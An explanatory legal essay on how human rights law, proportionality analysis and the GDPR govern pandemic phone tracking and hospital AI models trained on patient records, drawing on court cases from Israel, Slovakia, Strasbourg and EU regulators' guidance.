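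Even in an emergency, a state cannot suspend, or derogate from, certain rights, including the right to life, freedom from torture and slavery, and freedom of thought and religion. It may still limit some of these rights, for example by restricting the size of church services during an epidemic. Absolute rights can be neither suspended nor limited. The Human Rights Committee confirmed in its General Comment 20 of 1992, reprinted in *General Comments and Recommendations*, that the ban on torture and cruel treatment in Article 7 is absolute. The same article forbids medical or scientific experimentation on anyone without their free consent.

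### Is research on existing records experimentation?

If training a model on old records counted as experimentation, the hospital would need every patient's consent, however many lives the model might save. The ban on experimentation without consent is absolute, unlike the prohibitions that threshold deontologists defend, which can be overridden when enough is at stake.

Article 7's wording leaves some room for this view, since it mentions "scientific" as well as medical experimentation and does not say that an experiment must affect the body. But the sentence on experimentation begins with "in particular" and follows the ban on torture and on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, which suggests that the drafters saw forced experiments as an example of such treatment. They wrote it after Nazi doctors had experimented on prisoners. General Comment 20 similarly addresses experiments that may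 damage the health of people who cannot consent. Copying blood results after a patient has gone home does not affect the patient's body or care. If Article 7 did cover it, a country that kept a compulsory cancer registry for research would break the same absolute rule as one that experimented on prisoners.

The better reading is therefore that research on existing records falls under the right to privacy, which the state may limit. With strong enough reasons, the state may allow records to be used without consent, but it may never allow an experiment on a person without their consent.

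The legal position may change when the hospital tries out its model. Using untested predictions to decide who goes to intensive care comes much closer to a medical experiment, because nobody knows how it will affect patients. The hospital could avoid this problem by first running the model without showing doctors its predictions, and comparing them with what happened to patients.

Patients also have rights that count in favour of the research. The social covenant requires states to take steps to prevent, treat and control epidemics, and recognises everyone's right to benefit from scientific progress. The right to life also requires states to protect people from serious threats. McGregor (2022), in *Regulating Digital and AI Technologies*, asks whether these duties could require states to use digital tools in a pandemic, and notes that international law gives only partial guidance on which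 measures to take. A patient could hardly demand that the hospital build one particular model, but the hospital cannot treat delay as legally neutral. The International Commission of Jurists, however, warns against assuming that public health takes precedence over other rights.

### The Siracusa conditions applied to phone tracking

Suppose a government orders phone companies to hand over everyone's location data so that it can find people who were near an infected person. To satisfy the Siracusa Principles, it would have to meet the following conditions:

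1. *Law.* A clear and public law must authorise the tracking before it begins. A minister's announcement is not enough.
2. *Purpose.* The population must face a serious health threat, and the tracking must aim specifically at preventing disease or caring for the sick. Officials may not use this power for anything else, so police access of the kind Singapore allowed would need its own law and its own justification.
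3. *Need.* The tracking must meet a pressing need, which the government has to show on objective grounds. If human tracers can handle the number of cases, the need is doubtful.
4. *Mildest means.* The government must not track everyone if a voluntary app or more tracers would achieve the purpose.
5. *Proportion.* The restriction must be proportionate to its aim.
6. *Equal treatment.* The government must not apply the measure arbitrarily or discriminate, for instance by tracking only an ethnic minority.
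7. *Remedy.* People must be able to challenge the tracking and obtain redress for abuse. Someone whom the system wrongly sends into quarantine needs an answer within hours or days, since a ruling a month later would come too late.

The state bears the burden of proof. A lawyer can check the conditions on legal basis, purpose and remedy largely by reading the statute, without weighing privacy against lives. These conditions work like the red lines that Gasser and colleagues recommended, and a parliament can meet them before an epidemic begins. Judging whether a measure is necessary and proportionate requires evidence about the particular outbreak.

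McGregor thinks general standards like these are hard to apply to new technology, especially to future risks. A government that holds data on a whole population's movements can combine it with other data and use machine learning to profile people's habits and associations, whereas a human contact tracer's notes have little use beyond tracing. States that acknowledged such risks tended to focus on privacy and data protection law, which McGregor considers incomplete protection.

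The 2023 principles fill some of this gap. Before a state starts collecting data, it should assess the effect on human rights and write an expiry date into the law. It should also arrange independent oversight and delete the data when they are no longer useful. But the principles also require states to anonymise the data, which is impossible for a central system designed to tell particular people to stay at home.

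### Proportionality and Alexy's formula

Courts in many countries test proportionality in four steps, asking whether a measure has a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether a milder measure would do so equally well, and whether the benefit justifies the loss. *Emergency Measures and COVID-19* (2020), issued by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) at the start of the pandemic, similarly calls for the least intrusive option among those that might work.

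Only the last step requires a direct comparison between the two sides. Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, devised a "weight formula" to show how judges make it. For a conflict between privacy (P) and health (H), it looks like this:

Weight of privacy relative to health = (I_P × A_P × R_P) / (I_H × A_H × R_H)

- I_P is how seriously the measure interferes with privacy, and I_H is how seriously health would suffer without the measure.
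- A_P and A_H are the importance of privacy and health in the abstract, apart from the case. If they are equal, they cancel out.
- R_P and R_H are the reliability of the evidence on each side.

A light interference scores 1, a moderate one 2 and a serious one 4. These scores double because Alexy believes that interference with a right becomes increasingly hard to justify as it becomes more serious. Reliable evidence scores 1, plausible evidence 1/2, and a claim that is merely not evidently false 1/4. Privacy takes priority if the result is above 1, and health does if it is below 1. If the result is exactly 1, Alexy leaves the choice to the legislature.

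The scores below are only an illustration. They assume that privacy and health are equally important in the abstract and that the loss of privacy is certain.

| Measure | Interference with privacy | Harm to health without it | Reliability of health evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory tracking by a security service | 4 | 4 | 1/2 | 4 / (4 × 1/2) = 2 |
| Voluntary app | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 / (2 × 1/2) = 1 |

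On these scores, the security service's tracking is disproportionate, while the result for the app is a tie, so parliament may introduce it. But a judge might regard the loss of privacy from tracking as light because phones already send location data to many companies. Changing that one score from 4 to 1 gives 1 / (4 × 1/2), or 0.5, which makes the tracking lawful.

If the app already reaches most contacts, tracking by the security service can prevent less additional harm, so I_H falls from 4 to 2 and the result rises from 2 to 4. This makes the tracking even harder to justify.

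Critics say that this presents judgement as arithmetic. The numbers aren't measurements, so judges can write down 4 if they dislike the tracking or 1 if they like it. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas complained that courts have no rational standards for such weighing. People who agree with Raz that some values have no common scale will also question how one can be divided by the other.

Alexy replies that the formula shows the structure of an argument but does not replace it. Each number stands for a claim, such as "this interference is serious", which the judge has to support with reasons and others can challenge. He points out that some of these claims are easy to defend, such as that compulsory health warnings on cigarette packets interfere only lightly with a manufacturer's business and that the harm from smoking is serious. To the objection that the two sides have no common scale, he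 answers that judges compare them from the standpoint of the constitution, which protects both.

The reply works well for the three grades but less well for the numbers attached to them. Suppose strict deletion rules reduce the interference from tracking to moderate, while the harm to health is serious and the evidence plausible. Alexy's scale gives 2 / (4 × 1/2), which is a tie, so parliament may go ahead with the tracking. If the grades were numbered 1, 2 and 3 instead, the result would be 2 / (3 × 1/2), or about 1.33, and the tracking would be unlawful even though the facts were the same. The formula is useful for finding where two judges disagree, but it should not decide a close case. It is also not an advance formula in Leslie's sense, because it fixes how the scores combine but leaves the scores themselves to judgement.

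### Israel's security service and the limits of urgency

In March 2020 Israel's government told the Israel Security Agency (Shin Bet) to look for people who had been near Covid-19 patients. The agency already had phone-tracking technology for use against terrorism. The health ministry gave it each patient's name, identity number and phone number. The agency reconstructed the patient's movements over the previous 14 days and identified everyone who had been close by for more than 15 minutes. The ministry then texted those people, telling them to isolate.

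The Supreme Court of Israel's *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020) dealt mainly with who had the power to order the tracking. The agency's statute let the government give it extra tasks, with a parliamentary committee's consent, to protect essential interests of "national security". The court's president, Esther Hayut, accepted that the phrase could cover an epidemic, but only if the danger was severe and so imminent that there was no time to develop a more suitable alternative. Covid-19 met that test in March, but by late April parliament had had several weeks to debate the question. The court ruled that tracking could not continue beyond 30 April without a statute, though it allowed a few extra weeks if legislation was under way.

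Hayut therefore did not need to decide whether the tracking was proportionate, but she called the violation of privacy particularly severe because a security service was using compulsory and partly secret methods on people who meant the state no harm. Justice Noam Sohlberg disagreed about the severity, which is I_P in Alexy's terms. He thought the additional loss of privacy was tolerable when location data were already so widely shared.

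The court also protected journalists, whose sources might stop talking to them if a security agency could see whom they met. A journalist who tested positive could refuse the tracking, speak to a human tracer instead and promise to warn any sources personally. Sohlberg dissented on this point because he thought people exposed to the virus had a right to hear about it as soon as possible. The exemption covered only about 5,000 journalists, so it did little to weaken the tracing effort.

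The government also proposed a bill to let the police use phone locations to check that people were isolating. It stopped pursuing the bill after a parliamentary committee held four detailed meetings with privacy and health experts. Hayut cited this as evidence that full legislation is worth having even in an emergency.

Parliament passed a temporary law on the agency's tracking in July 2020, by 48 votes to 23. The government could authorise tracking for up to 21 days at a time, after considering the danger from the disease, the alternatives, the benefit and the harm to privacy. Judges normally reject a measure as unnecessary only if a milder one would work about as well. Hayut read this law as stricter, because its wording could require the government to accept a "suitable" alternative that worked less well. The law would have expired after six months, but parliament dissolved over the budget,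 and a constitutional provision automatically extended it until July 2021.

By then four civil society groups had challenged it. The Supreme Court of Israel decided their case, *בג"ץ 6732/20* (2021), on 1 March. Hayut noted that the government had authorised tracking 12 times without a break. During those months human tracers had increased from about 1,000 to 3,000, and most people over 60 had received a vaccine, but the authorisation still covered every patient. More than half of the people who received a message had objected, and about two-thirds of the objections had succeeded, so at least a third of the messages were wrong. Tamar Hostovsky Brandes's *Tracking Citizens* (Verfassungsblog, 2021) puts the share of wrong messages at about 40 per cent and explains that the system could confuse people on different floors of the same building. According to the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021),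 tracking alone had accounted for 7 per cent of detected cases as of December, though officials said it had helped to save many lives.

Six of the seven judges ruled against the government's use of the law but did not strike down the law itself. They restricted tracking to patients who did not cooperate with human tracers. *The legality of using surveillance technology*, a summary by Israel's mission in Geneva, says the court also gave the government two weeks to write specific rules. Israel's privacy regulator had proposed much the same restriction the previous October, but the government had rejected it and told the court that the public might see selective tracking as law enforcement.

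Hayut's main complaint was that the government had set no clear, measurable criteria, and that nobody could tell from its decisions how much weight it had given to each of the four considerations. This bears on Leslie's doubt about formulas. The court did not say what the weights should be, but it wanted something closer to an advance rule than ministers had been using. Without one, it could not check whether they had changed their minds when the facts changed.

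Justice Isaac Amit wrote that Israel was the only Western democracy to enlist its secret service against the virus (Michigan Public, 2021). This suggests milder methods were available, but another judge, Daphne Barak-Erez, warned that comparisons have limited value because some countries may simply have lacked the technology. Israel's voluntary app was a weak alternative at the time. It had about a million installations against a target of 1.68 million, and the health ministry had stopped advertising it. Hostovsky Brandes argues that the secret service's tool reduced the government's motivation to develop anything else. If she is right, a government can make an intrusive measure look necessary by neglecting the alternatives, and a court that considers only the options available when it rules will miss this.

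### Slovakia's telecom law

In March 2020, Slovakia's parliament passed an emergency amendment that required phone companies to keep identification and location data on nearly all their customers. The public health authority could obtain the data by written request and keep it until the end of the year at the latest. Members of parliament challenged the law, and on 13 May the Constitutional Court suspended parts of it until it could fully decide the case.

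In *PL. ÚS 13/2020* (2020), the Constitutional Court of the Slovak Republic accepted that a pandemic could justify interfering with privacy. But the law allowed the authority to identify users "for the purposes of life and health", which the court found so vague that nobody could predict how officials would apply it.

Another provision let the authority find out whom to notify about new health measures. Its purpose was clear, but the phone companies could send the messages themselves, so the court suspended the authority's access to the data. The court left in place the companies' duty to collect the data they needed for such messages. Nobody had challenged the use of anonymised data for statistics.

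The law also lacked safeguards. In a press release, the Constitutional Court of the Slovak Republic (2020) listed what was missing:

- a requirement to try less sensitive sources and less restrictive methods first;
- independent supervision of how the state used the data;
- a high standard of data security;
- deletion at a definite time once the purpose was achieved;
- a duty to inform the people concerned.

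Parliament had to put these guarantees in a statute, because the government could remove them from a regulation at any time. The court explained its views at length to help the authorities find a lawful technical solution.

Because this was an interim decision, the judges did not carry out a full proportionality test, so they did not have to decide whether the number of lives the data might save was worth the loss of privacy. The decision supports Leslie's claim that the law can rule out some options whatever people think about the underlying values. But that limit may be modest, since parliament could correct most of the faults by drafting a better law. Writing in 2023, Villarreal knew of no national court that had rejected digital tracing as such, only courts that had objected to how governments did it.

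### The European Court of Human Rights

The European Convention on Human Rights binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe, including Slovakia. Article 8 protects private life but permits interference that has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society, for instance to protect health. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg is the final authority on what the Convention means.

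The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Škoberne v. Slovenia* (2024) is its most relevant to phone tracking. Slovenian law had required phone companies to keep records of everybody's calls for 14 months, and prosecutors used these records against a judge accused of taking bribes. The court found a violation of Article 8 because the companies had to keep data on all users, without limiting it to what was strictly necessary. Prosecutors' good reasons for looking at one man's records did not justify collecting everyone's. The same reasoning would weigh heavily against a health ministry that stored records of a whole population's movements in case some proved useful.

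The European Court of Human Rights has given states more freedom over public health than over crime. In *Vavřička v. the Czech Republic* (2021), it considered a Czech law that required parents to have their children vaccinated against nine diseases. The authorities had fined one father about €110, and nurseries had turned away unvaccinated children. The court found no violation, by 16 votes to one. It noted that vaccination also protects people who cannot have the vaccine, that the law made medical exceptions, and that no child was vaccinated by force.

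The vaccines in that case had a long safety record, and the diseases were familiar. A government that introduced a new tracing system would have much weaker evidence of its benefit. Under *Vavřička* it could expect some leeway on whether to trace contacts, but *Škoberne* suggests it would have to limit whose data it kept and for how long.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe has also written a treaty specifically on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and its early signatories included the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel. The convention binds only signatories that ratify it, and it takes effect about three months after five have done so, including at least three Council of Europe members.

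Parties must assess and act to reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, and they must give people an effective way to complain. These duties cover public authorities and companies that act on their behalf. For other companies, each party may apply the same duties or deal with the risks in another way.

A party need not apply the convention to AI systems that protect its national security interests, although it must still respect its other human rights obligations. Israel's Supreme Court accepted in 2020 that an epidemic could count as a matter of national security under the security agency's statute. A government might assign a tracing system to its security service and use a similar argument to claim that the convention does not apply.

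The convention also exempts research and development of AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless "testing or similar activities" could interfere with human rights. The convention would clearly cover the hospital's model if doctors tried it out on new patients. It is less clear whether training on old records is a "similar activity". Using identifiable records without consent interferes with privacy, but a government could argue that the exception is meant to leave early research alone. Patients therefore have to rely mainly on data protection law at the training stage.

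## What data protection law requires of AI projects in a pandemic

The GDPR still applies during an epidemic, and its drafters wrote some of its exceptions with epidemics in mind. If the hospital that wants to train an intensive care model is in an EU country, it has to answer several legal questions before it uses the records, and the emergency changes some of the answers.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, issued two sets of guidelines for Covid-19 in April 2020. *Guidelines 03/2020 on the processing of data concerning health* covers research on patients' data. *Guidelines 04/2020 on the use of location data and contact tracing tools* covers both location data used to model the spread of the virus and tools that warn people who have been near a carrier. Neither text binds a court, but the regulators who wrote them also decide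 which projects to investigate.

The EDPB took the view that neither data protection nor the freedom of science takes precedence, and that people have to balance the two while respecting the essence of both. The GDPR therefore gives hospitals a list of conditions, but no ranking of values.

### Are the records personal data?

The GDPR protects living people who can be identified from the data. It does not cover patients who have died, so under the GDPR their data is the easiest to include in a project, even though they can no longer consent. Medical confidentiality may still protect them, and some countries add their own rules. Denmark, for example, extends data protection for ten years after death.

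A hospital that replaces living patients' names with codes is still subject to data protection law, because it keeps the key. Whether the law also applies to a university that receives the coded records without the key was less certain until the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from people who lost money in a bank's collapse and passed coded versions to the consultancy Deloitte without the key. According to William Fry's *The EDPB's anonymisation standard*, the court held that coding can, depending on the circumstances, prevent anyone but the original holder from identifying people. The same data can therefore be personal for the sender but not for the recipient. But the court also held that the SRB's duty to inform people of the recipients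 of their data depended on whether the data was personal for the SRB, so Deloitte's lack of a key did not excuse it.

By the same reasoning, a university might fall outside the GDPR while the hospital remained bound by it and had to tell patients where their records were going. This would also depend on the university being unable to identify anyone. Intensive care records contain exact times, ages and rare conditions. Early in an outbreak, when a district has a dozen cases, somebody local may be able to recognise a neighbour from a date of admission and an age.

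The EDPB has drafted new guidelines on anonymisation that take account of the ruling, according to *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (IDPC, Malta's regulator, 2026). Under the draft, information is anonymous if it does not relate to an individual or if nobody can identify the individual it concerns, according to *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (Inside Privacy, 2026). Public consultation closed on 30 October 2026.

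The same question arises for the trained model, which may retain details of patients. In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB said that AI models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of someone extracting a person's data from it, either directly or by querying it, is insignificant. The EDPB also said that regulators may order a developer who trained a model unlawfully to erase the data or even the model itself. A hospital that ignores the law to save three weeks could therefore have to delete its model during the epidemic.

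The emergency relaxes nothing at this stage, since whether someone can identify a patient is a question of fact.

### Two legal grounds for one project

If the records are personal data, the hospital needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. It also needs a ground under Article 9, which otherwise forbids the use of health data.

| Reason for using the records | Article 6 | Article 9 | Main difficulty in an epidemic |
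|---|---|---|---|
| The patient agrees | 6(1)(a) | 9(2)(a) | Many patients cannot answer, and any who agree may withdraw |
| Protecting public health | 6(1)(e) or (f) | 9(2)(i) | An EU or national law must provide for it |
| Scientific research | 6(1)(e) or (f) | 9(2)(j) | An EU or national law must provide for it |
| Saving someone's life | 6(1)(d) | 9(2)(c) | The patient must be incapable of consenting |

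Article 6(1)(e) of the GDPR covers tasks in the public interest, and Article 6(1)(f) covers an organisation's "legitimate interests", unless the interests of the people in the data outweigh them. A public hospital carrying out its official tasks must rely on Article 6(1)(e). The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), still a draft, say that private bodies may also rely on it if the relevant law covers their work. The draft also allows researchers who rely on legitimate interests to give significant weight to the benefit real science brings to society.

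The GDPR's rule on using data to save lives suits cases such as an unconscious patient whose doctor needs to see a record from another hospital. Few lawyers would extend it to training a model on thousands of past patients' data, even in an epidemic and even if the model might save someone later, because Article 9 has separate grounds for research and public health.

Consent is a weak basis here, even for patients who can give it. The EDPB says that consent must be free, specific and informed, and that a clear imbalance of power can make it invalid. It saw no such imbalance in a survey whose participants did not depend on the researchers, but a patient who has just come off a ventilator depends on the hospital. If patients withdraw their consent, the hospital must stop using their data and normally delete the data, although its earlier use of them remains lawful.

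Hospitals have a better option if they follow Marcus's advice and ask patients on admission, before any epidemic. They could then seek "broad consent" to an area of research whose exact purposes are not yet known. The EDPB would accept this if the researchers follow recognised ethical standards and add safeguards to make up for the vagueness.

The grounds for research and public health do not require consent, but they depend on legislation that differs from country to country. Since 2024 a German statute has let hospitals reuse their own patients' records for medical research, normally in coded form. Ireland's Health Research Regulations of 2018 made explicit consent a standard safeguard. Researchers who could not obtain it had to persuade a special committee that the public interest in the research significantly outweighed the need for consent. An amendment in 2021 exempted some low-risk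 studies of old records. A project could therefore go ahead in one country but have to wait for a committee's decision in another, even if its benefits and risks to patients were the same in both.

Article 9 gives "serious cross-border threats to health" as an example of what the public health ground covers, so the ground is easier to invoke in an epidemic. But it still requires a supporting law, even in an emergency. If a country has no such law, its parliament must pass one or the hospital must ask its patients for consent.

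### England's emergency notices

England already had such a law, the 2002 regulations on communicable diseases that OpenSAFELY's research relied on. Matt Hancock used them in March 2020 to send notices to the health service, family doctors and local authorities. The notices lifted the ordinary duty of medical confidence for work on Covid-19, but not the requirements of the GDPR, which still applied in the United Kingdom that year.

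The notices were due to expire on 30 September 2020. The government renewed them several times and let them lapse on 30 June 2022. Patients can normally opt out of having their confidential records used for research and planning, but the opt-out generally did not apply to work on Covid-19.

These notices are a fairly good example of an advance rule. Parliament had decided 18 years earlier that controlling an epidemic could override medical confidence, so nobody had to settle that question during the emergency. Because the notices expired, ministers had to reconsider them, though a minister who can renew a power without a vote may do so out of habit. The rule also left others to do most of the weighing of competing values, because it allowed organisations to share records for Covid-19 without specifying which projects justified it.

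### What patients may know and refuse

The GDPR normally forbids organisations to use data for a purpose incompatible with the one they were collected for, but it presumes that research is compatible with the original purpose. A hospital that wants to train a model on data from diagnostic blood tests therefore need not show that patients would have expected this use. The EDPB adds that the hospital must still check that the new use is lawful, and can often rely on the same legal basis as before.

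The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) wants researchers who reuse patient records to inform patients individually, a reasonable time before the project begins, so that they can object. If the records come from another organisation, Article 14 of the GDPR exempts researchers when informing patients is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB interprets "impossible" strictly and expects very few researchers to meet that standard. If the obstacle later disappears, they must inform patients at once. Having a large number of patients with no contact details could count as disproportionate effort, but the researchers would then have to protect patients in other ways, such as by publishing the information.

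A hospital that trains a model on its own patients' records has a stricter duty to inform those patients than a university that obtains the records from the hospital. Article 13 applies to data collected directly from people, and its only exception is for people who already have the information. The European Commission has proposed adding an exception for research. The June 2026 draft in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would let the hospital publish the information instead if reaching people individually was impossible or took disproportionate effort. Until that becomes law, a careful hospital will write to the patients it can reach and put up notices for the rest.

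Patients may also ask to see their data or have them erased, and may object to the project. The hospital may refuse to erase records if doing so would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it, and may reject an objection if a task in the public interest requires the data. National law may restrict some of these rights further for research. But the European Data Protection Board stated in April 2020 that an outbreak does not in itself suspend these rights, and that any restriction must go no further than strictly necessary.

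### Hungary suspends data rights

A Hungarian government decree of 4 May 2020 suspended people's rights to see, correct or erase their data, or to object to its use, where an organisation was using the data to fight the coronavirus. The usual one-month deadline for answering a request would begin only when the "state of danger" ended, and it had no fixed end date.

The GDPR allows governments to restrict these rights by law to protect public health. In a statement on 2 June, the EDPB said a pandemic alone was not a sufficient reason. A government had to show why each restriction was necessary, and suspending rights without a clear time limit amounted to a blanket suspension that destroyed their essence.

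The EDPB had no power to strike down the decree. The Hungarian government ended the state of danger later that month, so the EU's courts never decided whether the EDPB was right. In the meantime, a Hungarian whom a health authority had wrongly listed as infected had no enforceable right to have the mistake corrected. Correcting such mistakes would have helped both the patient and the epidemic response, so suspending this right weakened privacy without benefiting public health.

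### Safeguards, minimisation and storage

Research receives these privileges only if it has the safeguards required by Article 89. The EDPB says that the hospital must use anonymous data if it can do the research that way. Otherwise it should at least code the records, encrypt them, restrict who can see them, log every access and make staff sign confidentiality agreements. It must also set a storage period that fits the length and purpose of the research. The GDPR lets researchers keep data longer than others may, and the EDPB gives the example of early results that lead to further projects.

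Under the GDPR, data minimisation means that data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary, which can still require many records. The EDPB advises researchers to work out what they need from a clearly stated research question. The hospital may not need addresses or a psychiatrist's notes, but it may well need data from several thousand patients for the model to work. It may also need to record ethnicity, which is sensitive too, to check whether the model underestimates some groups' risk.

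When a project is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the organisation must assess its impact on them before starting. A new kind of model trained on thousands of health records almost certainly requires this assessment. If a hospital's assessment finds a high risk that it cannot reduce, the hospital must consult the regulator, which has up to eight weeks to give advice and can extend this by six weeks. That could take longer than asking for consent, so hospitals have a strong incentive to design projects well enough to avoid the consultation.

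Governments did not always do the assessment. England launched its Test and Trace programme on 28 May 2020. In July the health department admitted that it had not assessed the programme's impact on privacy as the law required, but only after the Open Rights Group, a British campaign group, had threatened to go to court. The programme continued. Stopping it because of a missing assessment would have been drastic, but the case suggests that a government in a hurry may leave the assessment until it can no longer affect the design.

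### Norway stops its tracing app

Norway applies the GDPR through the European Economic Area, although it is not in the EU. On 16 April 2020 its Institute of Public Health launched Smittestopp ("infection stop"), an app that recorded GPS positions and Bluetooth contacts and sent both to a central store. The institute wanted to warn people who had been near an infected person and to study how the population moved.

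On 12 June the Norwegian Data Protection Authority gave notice that it intended to temporarily ban the app from using personal data. It noted that few people in Norway were infected, that only about 600,000 of the country's 5.4 million people were actively using the app, and that the institute had tested the warnings in only a few municipalities. The institute had not shown that it needed location data, and users could not agree to contact tracing without also agreeing to research. Three days later the institute stopped collecting data and said it would delete what it had. Its director, Camilla Stoltenberg, disagreed with the decision and warned that it would leave Norway less prepared if infections rose.

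The regulator took much the same approach as the EDPB had in its Guidelines 04/2020. The EDPB advised that tracing apps should be voluntary and did not need to track users' locations, because information on who had been near whom was enough. Statewatch's *European Data Protection Board* quotes the EDPB's general view that such tools should serve "to empower, rather than to control, stigmatise, or repress individuals".

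The regulator might have judged proportionality differently if infections had been rising quickly in June, or if two million people had been using the app. Its objections to location data and to the lack of choice would have applied even in a second wave, but the institute could have avoided both by designing the app differently, as it eventually did with the decentralised version it launched that December. Norway went without an app for six months, but there was little evidence that the first version had prevented infections, so the ban probably led to few deaths.

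### When a prediction becomes a decision

Training the model and using it on patients are legally separate activities. A hospital that relies on the research ground to train the model will normally need another ground to use it on patients, such as Article 9(2)(h), which covers medical diagnosis and care.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, and a refusal of intensive care would surely count. The right may apply even when doctors make the final decision and a model only provides a risk score. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, which concerned a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case was about loans, but the reasoning would fit a ward where doctors nearly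 always follow the risk score.

Article 22's restriction on fully automated decisions has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Decisions that rely on health data, however, are allowed only with explicit consent or under a law based on a substantial public interest. The ordinary grounds for using health data in research and public health are not enough. A hospital could therefore lawfully train a model without patients' consent and still be barred from letting it allocate beds on its own. This rule continues to apply in an emergency unless parliament legislates otherwise.

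The protection depends on doctors having time to disagree with the model. In the worst weeks of an epidemic they may have a minute for each patient, and hurriedly signing off on a computer's recommendation isn't real human involvement. Hospitals could check for this by counting how often doctors overrule the model. A rate near zero would suggest either that the model is excellent or that nobody is really reviewing its advice, and comparing patient outcomes would help to show which.

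Guidelines 04/2020 similarly said that qualified staff should supervise the algorithms in contact tracing apps, and that an app should not decide on its own what advice to give someone after an alert. Many apps still sent automatic advice to isolate.

### Sending data abroad

Epidemics cross borders, and so does the research, but the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area. The EDPB sets out three routes:

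- The European Commission may have decided that the other country protects data adequately.
- The sender and recipient can agree on safeguards, usually standard contract clauses that give patients enforceable rights.
- If neither is available, the sender can use an exception, such as the patient's explicit consent or an important reason of public interest.

The emergency makes the most difference to the third route. The EDPB accepted that fighting Covid-19 was an important public interest, and that both public bodies and private ones, such as a research institute helping to develop a vaccine, could rely on it. It saw this mainly as a temporary measure for initial transfers. A long project that repeatedly sends data abroad needs proper safeguards.

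Those safeguards are sometimes unobtainable. Federations of European academies reported in 2021 that the GDPR had affected more than 5,000 joint projects with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 2019 alone. The NIH, as a federal agency, could not sign the standard clauses, partly because they would have subjected it to foreign courts. The EU's 2023 data agreement with the United States does not solve the problem, because it covers companies that sign up to it and not federal agencies. Researchers have a legitimate grievance, since nobody doubts that the NIH can keep data secure. The European view is that security is not enough, because patients also need someone to complain to.

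### Israel's agreement with Pfizer

In January 2021 Israel's health ministry made an agreement with Pfizer, its American vaccine supplier. Pfizer would deliver enough doses for a rapid campaign, and the ministry would give the company weekly figures on infections, severe illness, deaths and vaccinations, broken down by age and other characteristics. The ministry published the contract later that month with parts blacked out.

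The GDPR did not apply, because Israel is outside the EU and the ministry was dealing with its own population. Even if it had applied, it might have made little difference, because the contract provided for totals rather than individual records. Totals are personal data only if a group is so small that they reveal something about its members. Critics in Israel warned of this risk and objected that the government had not consulted the public whose health data it was trading.

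A study by the ministry and Pfizer, published in *The Lancet* that May, found that two doses were about 95 per cent effective against infection with the variant then common in Israel. Other governments could use that figure in their own planning.

Data protection law barely addresses whether such a bargain is fair. Israel could offer the figures because nearly everyone there belongs to one of four health funds with electronic records. A country with paper files had nothing comparable to trade and waited longer for its vaccine. This is unequal even if no Israeli patient lost any privacy, and a privacy regulator has no power to decide whether it is just.

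### Did the rules delay life-saving research?

The EDPB maintained in 2020 that data protection rules "do not hinder measures taken in the fight against the COVID-19 pandemic", but many researchers found that they did. Life-science organisations tend to see the rules as a constraint, according to DLA Piper's *EDPB Guidelines on Scientific Research* (2026), and Stephenson Harwood's *The European Data Protection Board Releases New Guidelines* (2026) describes "diverging approaches" in different member states. Both law firms sell compliance advice, so they have some interest in describing the rules as complicated. But the EDPB itself acknowledges in its draft guidelines that the GDPR does not fully harmonise the rules on research and leaves ample room for national laws, which those guidelines do not discuss.

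Even if the GDPR permits a project, a national statute, a cautious hospital lawyer or an unsigned contract may still hold it up. A study across five countries has to meet the rules of the strictest country or leave out that country's patients. A lack of guidance made caution more likely. The EDPB said in April 2020 that more detailed guidance on health research was already in its work plan, and it adopted a draft in April 2026.

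Nobody has measured how many people died because of such delays. An estimate would require knowing which blocked studies would have produced a useful result, and the record of Covid-19 prediction models suggests that most would not have. The complaint is most convincing for large trials and for studies of rare complications, where researchers need patients from several countries to find anything.

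Defenders of the rules argue that patients let hospitals keep detailed records only because they trust the hospitals. England provides some evidence. In 2021 the health service announced a plan, separate from the emergency notices, to collect family doctors' records in a central database for planning and research. Many people heard of it only weeks before it was due to start. More than a million opted out of data sharing in June alone, and the government postponed the scheme indefinitely. Opt-outs on that scale permanently harm research, because the people who opt out probably differ from everyone else.

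The plan was probably lawful, so the episode does not prove that strict law creates trust. People objected to the short notice and were unsure who would use the data. A hospital that meets every legal condition but tells nobody what it is doing could face the same reaction. Researchers find the duty to inform patients the most burdensome part of the GDPR in an emergency, but it is also the part that would have helped most here.

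### EU legislation since 2024

The EU has responded to fragmentation with a regulation on the European Health Data Space, in force since March 2025. From March 2029, researchers will be able to apply to a national access body for a permit to use health records held by many organisations. Permitted purposes include protecting against cross-border health threats and training AI systems. Researchers will work on the data inside a secure computer system, and the regulation bans them from trying to identify patients. Patients may opt out, though countries can override an opt-out for some important public purposes.

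This would provide the legislation that Article 9 requires and make studies across several countries much easier. An access body normally has three months to decide on an application, which may be too slow for the first wave of an epidemic, so the permit would be more useful for a hospital's second model than for its first.

Under the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, a public body can require a company to hand over data in a public emergency if the body cannot get the data in time by other means. A health ministry could use this to get movement data from a phone company for a forecasting model. The company has five working days to refuse or ask for changes. The ministry must justify the request, and personal data should be coded where possible. Bodies investigating crime cannot use the procedure, a limit that Singapore's tracing system lacked. The Council of the EU's June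 draft would allow compulsory requests only in public emergencies, not for other kinds of exceptional need. Authorities would also need to have determined or declared the emergency under EU or national law, so a WHO declaration alone would apparently not be enough.

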